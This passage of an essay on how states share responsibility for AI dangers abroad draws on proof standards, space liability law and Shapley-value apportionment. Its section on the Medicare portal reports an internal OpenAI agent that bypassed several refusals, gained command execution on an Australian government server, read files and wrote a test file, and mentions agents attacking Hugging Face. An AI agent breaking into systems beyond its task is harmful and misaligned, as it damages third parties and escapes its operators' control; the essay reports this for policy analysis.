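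In court, Ghana would normally carry the burden of proof. But the company has its safety test results, and its home state can demand to see them, whereas Ghana can't. If Ghana had to prove its case, the company could defeat the claim by keeping its records private. Under a fairer rule, Ghana would have to give a reasonable ground for suspicion, such as published tests on a similar model, and the home state would then have to show that this model adds little to the danger.

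The right standard of proof depends on how bad each kind of mistake would be. Suppose that wrongly charging the home state would cost it 20 million dollars, while wrongly excusing it would leave Ghana with 180 million dollars in expected losses that better monitoring would have prevented. If *p* is the probability that the model adds substantially to the danger, the expected cost of a wrongful charge is (1 − *p*) × 20 million, and that of a wrongful excuse is *p* × 180 million. Charging the state therefore has the lower expected cost whenever *p* is above 10%. By the same calculation, a criminal court that treats convicting an innocent person as ten times as bad as acquitting a guilty one should require a probability of guilt of about 91%.

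Even 10% may be too strict for Ghana. An innocent prisoner has lost years of his life for nothing, but if the model turned out to be harmless, Ghana would still have a better system for detecting diseases. The money wouldn't have been wasted, although the wrong country would have paid.

Rules of evidence should be looser for the same reason. A criminal court might refuse to hear a stolen document or a second-hand report, partly because the accused can't question whoever wrote it. A government deciding whether to fund disease monitoring could reasonably consider a leaked safety test, an experiment on the model without its safeguards, or a survey of virologists. It should still check how reliable they are. A rival government could forge a leak to embarrass the home state, and a model without safeguards may be more dangerous than the one people can use, although someone may be able to remove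 the safeguards if the model is downloadable.

One objection to acting on suspicion is that almost any industrial country might suspect that it had contributed to almost any trouble abroad, so the principle would no longer pick anyone out. Barry's word "substantially" helps here, as does his modest demand that agents "undertake efforts". The first effort could be an investigation, and the duty would end there if good tests showed that the model gave amateurs no real help. Paying on suspicion also isn't an admission of guilt, since it would be wrong to blame a state on a 10% probability even if it were right to ask it for money.

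Barry also means his generosity for people who are badly off. If Switzerland made the same request, it could pay for its own monitoring, and a wrongful refusal might cost it only the 20 million dollars. Wrongly refusing the request would then be as bad as wrongly granting it, and the threshold of proof would rise to 50%, roughly the standard in an ordinary civil case. Poor states exposed to the danger should therefore need less proof than rich ones.

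### When does a state answer for its companies?

In these examples, the home state pays for what a private company did. That needs justifying, since we don't usually make Italy pay when an Italian driver hits a pedestrian in France. A state can be involved in a company's conduct by directing it, licensing it, subsidising it or failing to regulate it.

A state is clearly responsible when it directs the company that causes the danger. The International Law Commission, a United Nations body of lawyers, set out the general rules in 2001. A private party's conduct counts as the state's when that party acts on the state's instructions or under its direction or control. If an intelligence agency tells an AI company to break into a foreign ministry, the break-in is the state's own act.

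In law, a subsidy doesn't normally make a state responsible for what the recipient does. During the 1980s, the United States financed, trained and armed the Contras, rebels fighting Nicaragua's government. The International Court of Justice held in 1986 that this support was itself unlawful, but that the Contras' abuses were not acts of the United States, because it had not had effective control over the operations in which they took place. The contribution principle, however, doesn't require control. A government that supplies cheap electricity for a project it knows is dangerous has contributed to the danger through its own decision. A government that merely paid for the engineers' schooling has contributed far less, since it would have paid whatever they went on to build.

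A state's responsibility for what it licenses depends on how much its regulator examined. An authority that issues driving licences doesn't approve any particular journey, so it isn't responsible for each crash. If a government examined a particular AI system, knew its test results and permitted its release, the government would share responsibility for any danger it had accepted.

The hardest case is a state that fails to prevent a danger others create. Miller considers whether a state that allows a factory to emit sulphur dioxide becomes responsible for the pollution, even if it had no direct part in producing it. He has doubts about cases where the regime has changed or citizens are powerless, but these have little bearing on what the United States permits today. A more serious objection is that failing to prevent something is not the same as causing it. If it were, every country that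 could have stopped the factory would have contributed to the pollution, and the contribution principle would become the capacity principle, under which those best able to deal with a danger should do so.

But the home state is in a different position from other countries because it claims the sole right to enforce rules on its territory. Peru, for example, can't send inspectors to an office in California or order it to halt a test. A landlord who keeps the only key to the boiler room has taken on the job of looking after the boiler, so he is more than a bystander if it explodes. International law has a similar idea in the duty of due diligence, which requires a state to take reasonable care that activities on its territory don't seriously damage other countries. The home state's inaction counts as a contribution to the danger only if the state should have known about the danger and could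 have reduced it.

### What happens when a satellite falls on another country

Governments avoided most of these questions when they wrote the law on space. The Soviet Union wanted to keep private companies out, while the United States wanted to let them in. As a compromise, the Outer Space Treaty of 1967 makes states responsible for their national activities in space, whether a public agency or a private company carries them out, and requires states to authorise and continually supervise the companies. Under the Liability Convention of 1972, a state is liable for damage caused by a space object if it launches the object, pays for the launch, or provides the territory or the launch site. Victims don't have to prove fault for damage on the ground or to aircraft in flight. If a private American rocket launched from Florida crushed a house in Zambia, Zambia could claim compensation from the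 United States without showing that anyone had been careless.

Canada brought the best-known claim. On 24 January 1978, Cosmos 954, a Soviet naval surveillance satellite carrying a nuclear reactor, broke up over north-west Canada and scattered radioactive debris across a vast area. Canadian and American teams spent months looking for the pieces, some of them radioactive enough to kill. Canada spent almost 14 million Canadian dollars on the search and clean-up but claimed only its additional expenses, which were just over 6 million. In April 1981 the Soviet Union agreed to pay 3 million without admitting liability.

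Nobody was hurt, but Canada argued that the debris had damaged property by making part of its territory unfit for use. It also complained that the Soviet Union had made the damage harder to limit by not warning it that the satellite was about to come down and by being slow to answer questions about the reactor. The satellite belonged to the Soviet state, so the claim didn't test the rule about private launches. It does show that a government can obtain money for a dangerous intrusion without proving fault, though Canada got only about half of what it asked for and a fifth of what it spent.

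Copying the rule for AI would be difficult. A satellite has a known launch site, and investigators can usually work out where the wreckage came from. A company might train a model in Texas, run it on computers in Ireland and let a firm in India modify it before a criminal in Brazil uses it. The United States, Ireland and India could each claim that another was the equivalent of the launching state. The rule would be much easier to apply when a developer's own agent does the damage during a test, because the developer has chosen the task and kept a record of what happened.

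### The Medicare portal

In June 2026, an agent of this kind broke into a government website in Australia. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* reports that OpenAI had asked the agent, an internal one without the usual safeguards of its public models, to research medical spending. Early on 19 June (18 June in California), the agent tried and failed to obtain non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare. It then turned to a portal that publishes statistics on Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, and found a way to run commands on the server without an account or password. It read parts of internal program files, obtained a list of files, and created a small test file on the server.

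The breach did little damage. Information Age reported in *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal* that the agent obtained aggregate health statistics and internal file names, and that OpenAI found no evidence it had reached patient records. The portal was an old system that the government wanted to replace. But the agent had bypassed several refusals, and Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) described the breach as possibly the first known case of an AI agent hacking a government website.

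OpenAI discovered the Medicare breach only when it reviewed earlier tests after its agents attacked Hugging Face, an American AI company, in July. Information Age found from emails and messages later released by the government that OpenAI's security team had recorded the breach by 12 August. OpenAI told Australia 29 days later, on 10 September, by emailing a public address for reporting security problems. Staff at Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare, didn't see the email for almost 36 hours. They took the portal offline on 15 September. The prime minister's office heard about the breach on 19 September, and the public on 24 September. HeadTopics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties* reports that Altman met the deputy prime minister about a week before the email. If that is right, OpenAI missed at least one earlier opportunity to tell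 the government.

The Queenslander's *OpenAI apologises for Medicare hack, creates task force* (2026) reported on 29 September that OpenAI had apologised and announced an Australian task force. A week later, Jason Kwon, its chief strategy officer, flew to Sydney to appear before a parliamentary inquiry. Altman had declined to come, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches* (2026). Kwon said the company had delayed because it wanted to understand more of the facts first. He also agreed that Australia might never have discovered the breach without the email, Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* reported. When the committee asked why nobody had contacted ministers, he said staff had treated the matter as a technical one, according to KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’*.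 He said OpenAI now monitors training in real time and had reported another hack to the state of New South Wales within 48 hours.

In November, the Australian government accepted all 18 recommendations of a review it ordered after the breach. Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* describes plans for a regulator that could penalise companies for failing to report incidents quickly, and a possible new offence for companies that don't take reasonable steps to prevent their models from doing harm. The government plans to introduce legislation in 2027. Until then, companies can largely decide for themselves whether to report incidents, as OpenAI and Anthropic both acknowledged, according to LBC's *Australia to create regulator after OpenAI agents broke into a government website*. HeadTopics reported that the Australian Federal Police hadn't opened an investigation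 because nobody had formally reported a crime, so the lack of an investigation doesn't settle whether OpenAI broke the law.

The contribution principle applies easily to OpenAI. The company chose the task, ran the agent and gave it access to the internet, and no criminal came between the agent and the damage. Even if nobody could have foreseen the break-in, OpenAI would be in the position of Miller's polluter and should pay for the investigation and repairs. It did have some warning from its own report on o1. Whether its precautions in June were careless depends on details of the test that aren't public. The delay is easier to judge, because wanting to gather more facts didn't justify withholding those OpenAI already had. From 12 August, it knew about a hole in a foreign government's server that the government didn't know about, and any other intruder could have used it until the portal went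 offline 34 days later.

OpenAI doesn't owe Australia a new portal, because the flaw was there before the agent found it and the government would have had to fix it anyway. Nor should the company pay for the whole period in which the server was exposed, since Australia also lost some time. The email sat unread for a day and a half, and the portal stayed online for four more days. OpenAI still owes the full amount for its own delay.

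It is less clear that the United States owes anything. No public evidence suggests that its government directed the test or knew about it. General support for the AI industry is too remote from this agent to matter much. If the United States contributed, it did so by failing to regulate. It could have required developers to cut agents off from the internet during risky tests, or to tell foreign victims promptly when something went wrong. The case for blaming it is fairly weak in June, when the public evidence of such behaviour by agents came mainly from exercises. The case is stronger after the attack on Hugging Face, since a rule on prompt notice could have spared Australia at least part of the 29-day wait.

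For a breach this small, the United States would owe Australia little money, particularly if OpenAI paid for the damage. Its main duty would be to make the company disclose what it knows and to require safer tests in future. It would owe more if OpenAI refused to pay, or if an accident cost more than the company could afford, because only the United States could have regulated the company at home. Under a rule like the one for space, Australia could have claimed directly from the US government without proving that the government was at fault. It would still have had to show damage, and a list of file names is much less serious than radioactive debris.

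Australia had advantages that most other exposed states lack. It could summon a senior executive to Sydney, and OpenAI wanted to repair its reputation there. Information Age reported that OpenAI had notified more than 100 organisations worldwide of incidents involving its agents. A poor country might have neither the staff to check such a notification nor the influence to demand a fuller one. If its claim depends on evidence that only the developer holds, the developer's home state should make sure the country gets that evidence.

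## How is responsibility divided when many states contribute to the same danger?

OpenAI alone ran the agent that broke into the Medicare portal, but most of the larger dangers from AI have several contributors, because companies in more than one country are building similar systems and watching each other's progress. Each of their governments can say that if its country stopped, a rival would build the same thing anyway.

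### The excuse that a rival will build it anyway

In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on developers to improve AI models more slowly, and Altman and Elon Musk backed him. According to *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown* (Garekar, 2026), President Trump rejected the idea because he sees AI as a contest with China that America must win. Cameron Stanley, a senior Pentagon official, said on 23 September that "unilateral disarmament is the wrong approach", as MeriTalk's *Pentagon Official* reported.

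Companies can make the same argument. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, its rules for handling dangerous models, originally committed it to pause if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* explains that the company justified a new version in February 2026 by arguing that if one developer paused while others went ahead without strong safeguards, the least careful companies would set the pace and the world could become less safe. Anthropic concedes that this situation hasn't arisen yet.

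The excuse combines a moral claim with a prediction that a rival would create at least as much danger if we stopped. *Trump backs unregulated AI to beat China* (The Conversation, 2026), by a scholar of international relations, disputes the prediction, arguing that an American slowdown would slow China too. It could do so by leaving Chinese companies with fewer advanced American models to learn from. Even if China did build the same system, it might take two years longer, and hospitals could use those years to secure their computers.

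A state is responsible for the danger it creates, even if it correctly predicts that another state would otherwise have created it. In the same way, a thief who takes a purse from an unlocked car should return it to the owner, even if another thief was about to take it.

A state might have a better excuse than the thief, because building the system first could be the least bad option. But it could still owe something, just as Ben could owe the old man for his wall despite having good reason to swerve round Ana. A state that builds powerful AI to stop a more reckless government from building it first would still owe protection to the people it endangers in Peru. The excuse also covers only the risks that the state has to run to stay ahead, and competition with China hardly explains why OpenAI left an agent free to attack Australian websites.

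### Two campfires and a hunting lodge

Lawyers have dealt with a similar problem about causation. Under the but-for test, someone causes a harm only if it would not have happened without what she did. The test usually gives the right answer, but Ferey and Dehez (2016), in *Overdetermined Causation Cases, Contribution and the Shapley Value*, discuss cases where it fails. In one, Rosaria and Vincenzo are camping separately in a dry forest, and each carelessly leaves a campfire burning. The fires spread, merge and destroy a hunting lodge. Either fire alone would have destroyed it.

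Suppose Rosaria and Vincenzo each start a fire, and either fire alone would have burned down the lodge. The but-for test clears both of them, because the lodge would have burned down without Rosaria's fire and also without Vincenzo's, so the owner has nobody to sue. If the United States and China each built a system that could cause the same catastrophe, each could clear itself by arguing that the other's system would have caused it anyway.

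The legal scholar Richard Wright developed a better test from earlier work by H. L. A. Hart, Tony Honoré and John Mackie. Under his NESS test, an act is a cause if it is a necessary element of a sufficient set, a set of conditions that was enough to produce the harm. Rosaria's fire, the dry trees and the wind together were enough to destroy the lodge, but the trees and wind alone were not. Her fire is therefore a cause, and by the same reasoning so is Vincenzo's.

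The NESS test also works when nobody could have caused the harm alone. Able, Baker and Charlie lean on Paul's car at the top of a mountain, and it rolls over the edge. One person couldn't have moved it, but any two could. None of the three was necessary, so none of them is a cause under the but-for test. Under the NESS test, Able is a cause because he and Baker were enough together and Baker alone was not. The same reasoning applies to the other two.

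Only conditions that actually existed can count as causes of the danger. If the United States has built a dangerous system and China has only planned one, China's plan can't replace the American system as a cause. If both have built one, both systems are causes.

The choice of test also affects how careful people are. Suppose Rosaria would need 10 dollars' worth of effort to put out her fire. If she expects Vincenzo to leave his burning, the but-for test lets her save the 10 dollars and owe nothing. He can reason the same way, and the lodge burns down. *Causation and the Incentives of Multiple Injurers* (Lando and Schweizer 2021) shows how such a rule can make each party careless because it expects the other to be. The paper finds, with some reservations, that the NESS test removes this problem. States would have the same poor incentive if they accepted each other's excuse that the harm would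 have happened anyway.

### The overloaded camel and the worn bridge

The NESS test identifies contributors but doesn't measure how much each contributed, and it can include causes from many years earlier. In 2012, researchers at the University of Toronto built a neural network that recognised images far better than its competitors. Today's leading models descend partly from that work, but it would be odd to make Canada responsible for a large share of the remedy.

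Miller offers a reason to discount early contributions like this one. He thinks the harm from greenhouse gases either grows faster than emissions or rises sharply past some threshold. By his estimate, emissions up to about 1985 would by themselves have warmed the planet by no more than 1°C. Most of the expected damage comes from adding later emissions to them, so the early emitters differ from a factory whose waste had already poisoned a river.

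This doesn't excuse everyone who contributes before the threshold. Miller imagines ten people crossing a desert who have foolishly hired one camel to carry their heavy bags. The first person's bags cause no trouble, but when the ninth adds hers, the camel collapses. All ten share the responsibility equally, because anyone could have predicted the collapse and the order of loading was irrelevant. Miller thinks the early emitters were different because they knew little about climate change and couldn't tell what later generations would do, and those generations could have cut back.

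The political philosopher Joseph Chan answered with another example. Two groups live in a remote place, and their only way out is a fallen tree trunk across a ravine. Group A crosses it regularly to trade, while group B uses it only occasionally, to get medical help. Then group B starts trading too, and the trunk turns out to have weakened and to need replacing. Chan thinks that group A should pay most of the cost because it has used the trunk so much more.

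Miller replies that this assumes every crossing weakened the trunk and that the groups owned it jointly. Suppose instead that the trunk would have lasted indefinitely if only group A had traded, but began to weaken rapidly when group B joined in. It would seem natural to share the cost of the new bridge, perhaps according to how much each group expects to gain from it.

The Toronto research resembles the harmless early crossings in Miller's version, because it endangered nobody at the time and the researchers couldn't have foreseen today's race. The companies now competing at the frontier are more like the travellers with the camel, because they are all adding to the danger at the same time and know that the others are too.

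The example of the bags leaves out competition. An AI company that expects a rival to release a model next week has a reason to cut its own testing short, whereas a traveller's bag weighs the same whatever the others pack. To add competition to the example, suppose that the first trader across the bridge each morning gets the best stall in the market. Group A starts running, so group B runs too, and running wears out the trunk much faster than walking. One day the trunk falls on a village in the ravine. Group A can't excuse itself by saying that the trunk would have held if group B had kept walking, because group A gave group B a reason to run.

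The villagers are in the position of the exposed states. Miller's suggestion about future gains could help the traders divide the cost of a new bridge, but they also owe something to the villagers, who never wanted to cross.

### Dividing a 12% risk

Suppose two states, Astria and Belmark, can each build advanced AI. If only one does, the risk of a catastrophe abroad is 4%. If both do, they race and cut back on testing, and the risk is 12%.

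If Belmark had stayed out, the risk would have been 4% instead of 12%, so Belmark adds 8 percentage points. Astria also adds 8 by the same reasoning, which makes 16 points when there are only 12 to divide. Holding each state responsible only for the risk it would have created alone assigns too little, because it covers 8 points and leaves out the 4 that come from racing.

The American mathematician Lloyd Shapley proposed a solution to this kind of problem in 1953. Each state's share, known as its Shapley value, is the average amount it adds when the states enter one at a time, taken over all possible orders. If Astria enters first, it adds 4 points and Belmark then adds 8. If Belmark enters first, the figures are reversed. Each state's share is therefore 6, and the two shares add up to 12. In effect, each is responsible for the 4 points it would have created alone and for half of the 4 that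 come from the race.

Ferey and Dehez's *Multiple Causation, Apportionment, and the Shapley Value* (2016) applies this method to people who have jointly injured someone. It also proposes that each wrongdoer should pay at least for the harm he would have done alone, and at most for the harm he added to what the others did. Under these limits, Astria's share could be anywhere from 4 to 8 points, and Belmark would bear the rest. The paper deals with past harm that a court can value in money, so applying the method to a risk goes beyond what Ferey and Dehez argue.

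An equal split doesn't account for how the race came about. Astria may have proposed a joint slowdown with inspections, and Belmark may have refused. Ferey and Dehez allow a judge to give each party a weight that reflects its misconduct or negligence. If Belmark is three times as much to blame for the race as Astria, it should be responsible for 3 of the 4 extra points, making the shares 5 for Astria and 7 for Belmark. Even if Belmark is entirely to blame for the race, Astria is still responsible for 4 points, because it would have created that much risk without a rival.

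If Astria started the race and Belmark built AI only to defend itself, Belmark would have created no risk without Astria. When Astria enters first, it adds 4 and Belmark adds 8, as before. But when Belmark enters first, it adds nothing and Astria adds all 12. The averages are now 8 for Astria and 4 for Belmark. Ferey and Dehez similarly treat accidents in which one person starts a harm and another makes it worse. The person who started it shares the cost of the damage that followed, while the person who made it worse never pays for damage done before he arrived.

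In a real race, both states would probably claim to be acting in self-defence. If both claims were true, neither would have built anything alone, so the whole 12 points would come from the race and each state would again owe 6. Both would also have had a strong reason to agree to stop, since an agreement would have removed the entire risk without leaving either facing an armed rival.

### Who else belongs in the calculation?

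Astria and Belmark may need help to build advanced AI. Only the Dutch company ASML sells the machines that print the most advanced chips, and factories in Taiwan make most of those chips. Suppose a third state, Corvia, supplies a machine that both Astria and Belmark need. Corvia can't create any risk alone, but its machine is necessary for any risk the other two create.

The Shapley value now gives Corvia 5⅓ of the 12 points and the two builders only 3⅓ each. If chips from a fourth state are also needed, each supplier gets 3⅔ and each builder 2⅓. The builders' combined share has fallen from 12 points to 4⅔, although they are racing as before. With enough indispensable suppliers, the states running the race would owe almost nothing.

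Responsibility should not extend to everyone whose help was necessary. Ferey and Dehez include only people who acted wrongfully, so a court would leave out the shop that sold Rosaria her matches. Likewise, a supplier should be counted only if it supplied a buyer that it knew, or should have known, was taking unreasonable risks. Even then, its weight should usually be smaller than a builder's, because the builder decides how to use the machine.

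This gives the Netherlands some responsibility, but much less than the first calculation suggests. Its government decides whether ASML may export its most advanced machines and has kept them out of China since 2019. If the government let ASML supply factories whose chips it knew would go to a reckless project, it would contribute to the danger through its own decision. It would contribute very little if the chips went to thousands of ordinary customers and one later turned out to be reckless.

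Poorer suppliers have an even stronger case for being left out. In *Artificial Intelligence (AI) and Global Justice*, Sahebi and Formosa (2025) describe how low- and middle-income countries provide minerals and labour for AI, often to the detriment of their environment and workers, and may miss many of its benefits. Requiring Congo to pay compensation because chips contain metal from its mines would add to that unfairness.

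The responsibility of a country that hosts data centres depends more on what it knew and what it offered than on whether the developer would have gone elsewhere. Host countries can usually make that claim, which is a version of the excuse that a rival would have done the same. Suppose a developer wants to train a risky model in Norway, but Norway first requires an independent safety test. If the developer moves to Malaysia because the government there waives the test, Malaysia has made the project more dangerous. A country that only supplies electricity to a well-tested translation service has not made that service more dangerous.

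Publishing an open-weight model, which anyone can download and change, creates a different problem because the developer can't take the copies back. Suppose Chinese, American and French companies have each published a model that could help criminals attack a hospital in Brazil. After an attack, each company can say that without its model, the criminals would have used one of the other two. If investigators find out which model the criminals used, that model counts as a cause under the NESS test.

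Often nobody will know which model the criminals used. The Supreme Court of California faced a similar problem in 1980 with DES, a drug that could cause cancer in the daughters of women who took it. The court allowed daughters to sue several manufacturers without proving which one had made the pills their mothers took, with each manufacturer liable in proportion to its market share. The home states of AI developers could similarly contribute to a fund according to how often people download each model. The shares would need adjusting, because one AI model may have much stronger safeguards than another, whereas the DES pills were all made to the same formula.

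### Can anyone measure the shares?

Nobody can say with confidence that one state would create a 4% risk or that a race would triple it. Governments would need to count something else, such as computing power, money or models. Even a perfect count could divide responsibility differently from the Shapley value. Ferey and Dehez imagine three firms that pour 50, 30 and 30 units of chemicals into a pond where 75 units are enough to kill the salmon.

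The fish die only if the large polluter and at least one of the two small ones contribute. Under the but-for test, the large polluter pays for everything, because the fish would have survived without it but would still have died if just one of the small polluters had stayed away. The Shapley value assigns 67% to the large polluter and about 17% to each small one. Dividing responsibility by volume would give shares of 45%, 27% and 27%.

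Jubb argues in *Contribution to Collective Harms and Responsibility* that if one factory produces 20% of the effluent in a river and another produces 80%, they should pay 20% and 80% of the cost of the damage. In his view, contributors should pay for what they could control. A firm controls how much it discharges, but not how much its rivals discharge or whether its own chemical happens to do the damage. This is a good reason for using a count, provided that it measures something that makes AI dangerous.

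The available counts differ widely. Those in the table come from the World Bank's report on AI models, Epoch AI's estimate of computing power in the AI supercomputers it could identify, Stanford University's AI Index and OpenRouter's usage figures. They cover different periods. The last column shows what China would pay if it and the United States split the whole cost.

| Measure | United States | China | China's share of the two-country total |
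|---|---:|---:|---:|
| AI models, up to May 2026 | 50% | 24% | 32% |
| Computing power in known AI supercomputers, March 2025 | 75% | 15% | 17% |
| Private investment in AI, 2024 | $109 billion | $9 billion | 8% |
| Text generated through OpenRouter, one week to early December 2026 | 19% | 73% | 79% |

China would therefore pay $8 million of a $100 million bill under one measure and $79 million under another. Each government would probably argue for the measure under which it owed less.

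The World Bank's count gives minor and leading models equal weight, so counting only frontier models would be better. But the result depends on where the frontier begins. In late 2026, a cut-off of 50 points on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index would have excluded every Chinese model, while a cut-off of 45 would have included the best one.

Investment includes money for safety research and for harmless products such as software that sorts invoices. The Stanford figures leave out public money, which matters a great deal in China. Spending is also a poor measure of what a developer can achieve. The Chinese company DeepSeek estimated that the final training run of its V3 model, released in December 2024, cost only about 5.6 million dollars, excluding earlier research and experiments.

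The OpenRouter figures leave out most use of ChatGPT and can't show what a criminal does with a downloaded model. Most of the text is probably harmless anyway.

The computing power developers use to train their most capable systems is probably the best starting point for dividing responsibility. More computing power generally produces more capable models, large data centres are hard to hide, and a state could lower its share by slowing down. Epoch AI's supercomputer figures are only a rough guide to this measure, because supercomputers also run finished models and do other work. A company can also gain some of a large model's abilities with little computing power by training a small model on its answers. Two developers may use the same amount of computing power even though one tests its system for three months and the other releases it at once. A fair agreement would reduce the share of the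 careful developer's home state and increase that of the other developer's.

### Does contributing always create a duty?

Jubb doubts that contributing to a collective harm always creates a special duty to its victims. He imagines a new supermarket that takes so many customers from the local shops that they close, and some of the shopkeepers fall into serious poverty. Every customer who switched contributed to this, but Jubb thinks they owe the shopkeepers no more than anyone else does, and that society as a whole should provide a safety net.

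Jubb compares the objections that people could make to different ways of sharing the cost. Customers who had to pay would need to work out how each shopping trip affected every shopkeeper, which would be a heavy burden when a much easier solution exists. Factories that pollute a river have a weaker objection, because they can choose how to dispose of their waste and they gain from doing it cheaply. If the public paid instead, the factories would have little reason to stop polluting. Jubb concludes that contributors should pay when they could have avoided contributing fairly easily, when paying wouldn't ruin them, and when the threat of having to pay wouldn't discourage too many worthwhile activities.

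Jubb doesn't discuss AI, but his doubt seems right about some of the harm AI may cause. If an American company's AI system wins customers from call centres in the Philippines, the workers who lose their jobs will need help. It is hard to see why the United States should owe them more than other rich countries do merely because the better product was American.

When AI endangers people's lives, the states behind it are more like the factories, because there are only a few of them and they can see what their companies are doing. Suppose that three extra weeks of testing by both Astria and Belmark would cut the risk from their race from 12% to 7%. They can avoid those 5 percentage points with little sacrifice, so on Jubb's account they should answer for them. Responsibility for the other 7 is harder to assign. If Belmark could avoid contributing only by giving up AI and letting Astria dominate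 it, Belmark could object that this was too much to ask.

The best reply to Jubb is that states have no safety net like the one in his example. The shopkeepers live under a government that can tax everyone to support them. There is no world government to do that for people in Peru, so if the contributors don't pay, the victims will probably bear the losses themselves. Belmark can complain that staying out of the race would have been expensive, but by Jubb's own method of comparing objections, the people in Peru have the stronger one, because they had no control over the danger.

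Jubb could answer that all rich states should build the missing safety net together, whether or not they contributed to the danger. Perhaps they should, but until they do, someone has to protect the people at risk. Even a perfect international fund would need to charge the racing states more than the others. Otherwise Denmark would pay for a danger it couldn't control, and Astria and Belmark would have less reason to slow down.

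Jubb thinks contribution works best as a ground of duty when the contributors act separately, as rival states do. If they work together, he would look instead at whether they took part. An incompetent concentration camp guard may imprison fewer people than his replacement would have, but he is still responsible. Likewise, if Britain joined a reckless American AI project and British engineers only slowed the work down, Britain would still share the duty to protect the people the project endangered.

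## Does being able to reduce the danger make a state responsible for doing so?

Denmark has no part in the race to build advanced AI, but it could pay for emergency generators in Peruvian hospitals. The capacity principle holds that those best able to deal with a harm or danger should do so, whoever caused it. It explains why Dev, the mason, had to shore up the old man's wall, and it could give Denmark a duty to people it has never endangered.

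### Being effective and being able to afford it

Miller thinks the capacity principle blends two considerations, how effective an agent would be and how much of a burden acting would place on it. *The Capacity to Aid*, a blog post on his argument, quotes his example of a rescue from drowning. The strongest swimmer on the beach may also be afraid of the water. If he is only slightly stronger than the next swimmer but would suffer much more, it isn't obvious that he should go.

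With AI, too, the state that can reduce the danger most effectively may not be the one that can do so most cheaply. Suppose the project with a 1 in 1,000 chance of killing 5 million people abroad is a training run in the United States. The US government could prevent all 5,000 expected deaths by halting it, but this would cost, say, 100 billion dollars in lost investment and growth, or 20 million dollars for each death. Denmark could prevent 20 expected deaths by spending 10 million dollars on generators for the exposed country's hospitals, or 500,000 dollars for each death.

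If we looked only at cost, we would give the job to Denmark, and 4,980 of the expected deaths would remain. We would tell the United States to halt the run if we looked only at effectiveness, even if a much cheaper measure would do nearly as well. Testing and security would prevent 4,000 of the expected deaths at 500,000 dollars each, so the United States could prevent 200 times as many deaths as Denmark at the same price. A fair comparison of states' capacities should therefore consider every measure open to each state, including the cheaper ones.

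*The Capacity to Aid* objects that cost isn't part of capacity. Two people on the beach can swim equally well, but one is in a swimsuit and the other is in work clothes that the sea would ruin. The paper holds that they are equally able to save the child and equally obliged to do it. They are equally able, but surely the one in the swimsuit should go, and we would think badly of him if he waited for the other. Whether or not we treat cost as part of capacity, we have to consider it before we can decide which state should act.

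### From a drowning child to a foreign hospital

The best-known argument for a duty based on capacity is in the philosopher Peter Singer's essay *Famine, Affluence and Morality*, written in 1971. He argues that if we can prevent something bad without sacrificing anything of comparable moral importance, we ought to prevent it. Someone who passes a shallow pond where a child is drowning should wade in, even though it will muddy his clothes and he did nothing to put her there. Singer thinks the duty is just as strong if the person in need is far away or if other people could help instead.

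This argument shows that those who can help should do so, but it doesn't settle which of them should act when many could. With some dangers from AI, only one state can help. For example, only the US government can order a Californian company to stop a test. With others, such as badly protected hospital computers in Peru, dozens of rich states could help equally well, and they need a further rule to divide the work.

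Robert Goodin's *Protecting the Vulnerable* (1985) offers a reason to single out particular agents. *The Vulnerability Principle*, a blog post on the book, explains that Goodin derives all our special responsibilities from the idea that we must protect people to the extent that they are especially vulnerable to our choices. For example, a patient on the operating table has a claim on her own surgeon that she doesn't have on an equally skilled surgeon in the next town. Goodin also rejects the common view that strangers are entitled only to what is left after we have looked after family and friends.

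If Goodin is right, people in Peru have a stronger claim on the United States than on Denmark, because American decisions about AI affect them more. Their dependence also grows as they use the technology. *Southern civil society groups call for fair AI governance* (Lean, 2026) cites an estimate by the research organisation RAND that American models received about 93% of visits to the main chatbot sites worldwide in August 2025, and Chinese models about 6%. If Peruvian clinics came to rely on an American model, a decision in Washington to cut off foreign users could immediately harm patients in Lima.

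Dependence doesn't create unlimited duties, though. Suppose a woman leaves her porch light on every night and fishermen begin to steer by it without her knowledge. Once she finds out, she shouldn't switch it off without warning, but she needn't keep it on forever. Similarly, the United States would owe Peru notice and enough time to find a substitute, but not permanent access. It would owe more if it had encouraged Peru to rely on American AI, and since July 2025 it has had an official programme to promote AI exports.

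### Who pays when the polluter can't?

In climate ethics, the capacity principle usually appears as ability to pay. Caney (2010), in *Climate change and the duties of the advantaged*, argues that polluters should generally pay for climate change, but that this leaves some costs uncovered. Many emitters are dead, some warming may have natural causes, and some emissions come from poor people who need them for a decent life. Caney calls the harm from these sources the Remainder and argues that the wealthy should deal with it, with a duty that grows with their wealth.

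Caney doesn't discuss AI, but AI's dangers would also leave a remainder. Criminals might use a model that nobody can identify to shut down a hospital in Ghana. The developer of a dangerous system might go bankrupt. A poor country might let AI run its power grid because it can't afford enough engineers, and the system might occasionally cause blackouts in a neighboring country.

Caney argues that rich states should pay for a problem that isn't their fault because someone blameless will bear the cost whatever we decide. If the rich don't pay, the poor or the victims must, and both have more reason to complain. He compares the rich to someone at a table whose neighbour suddenly falls seriously ill, and who should help despite not having caused the illness. He accepts that the duty must not become too demanding.

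Kingston (2021), in *International Law as a Basis for a Feasible Ability-to-pay Principle*, notes that helping a sick neighbour at dinner may take little effort, whereas remaking a country's energy supply is expensive. But Kingston thinks a duty to help can still hold when helping requires a large sacrifice. If the person fell ill in a remote forest and the emergency services asked you to wait with him for several hours, you should stay even if you would miss a crucial job interview.

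Kingston is more worried that sceptical citizens and officials won't accept the comparison, because they see states as competitors rather than companions at a table. Kingston therefore limits ability to pay to goals that states have already agreed to pursue together. This version would be easier to defend in Washington or Beijing, but it does little for people whom AI endangers now. The signatories of the Bletchley Declaration acknowledged the danger without agreeing on how far to reduce it, and a state could avoid the duty by never agreeing to a goal. Kingston's version is therefore better suited to dividing the costs of an existing treaty than to showing that states should make one.

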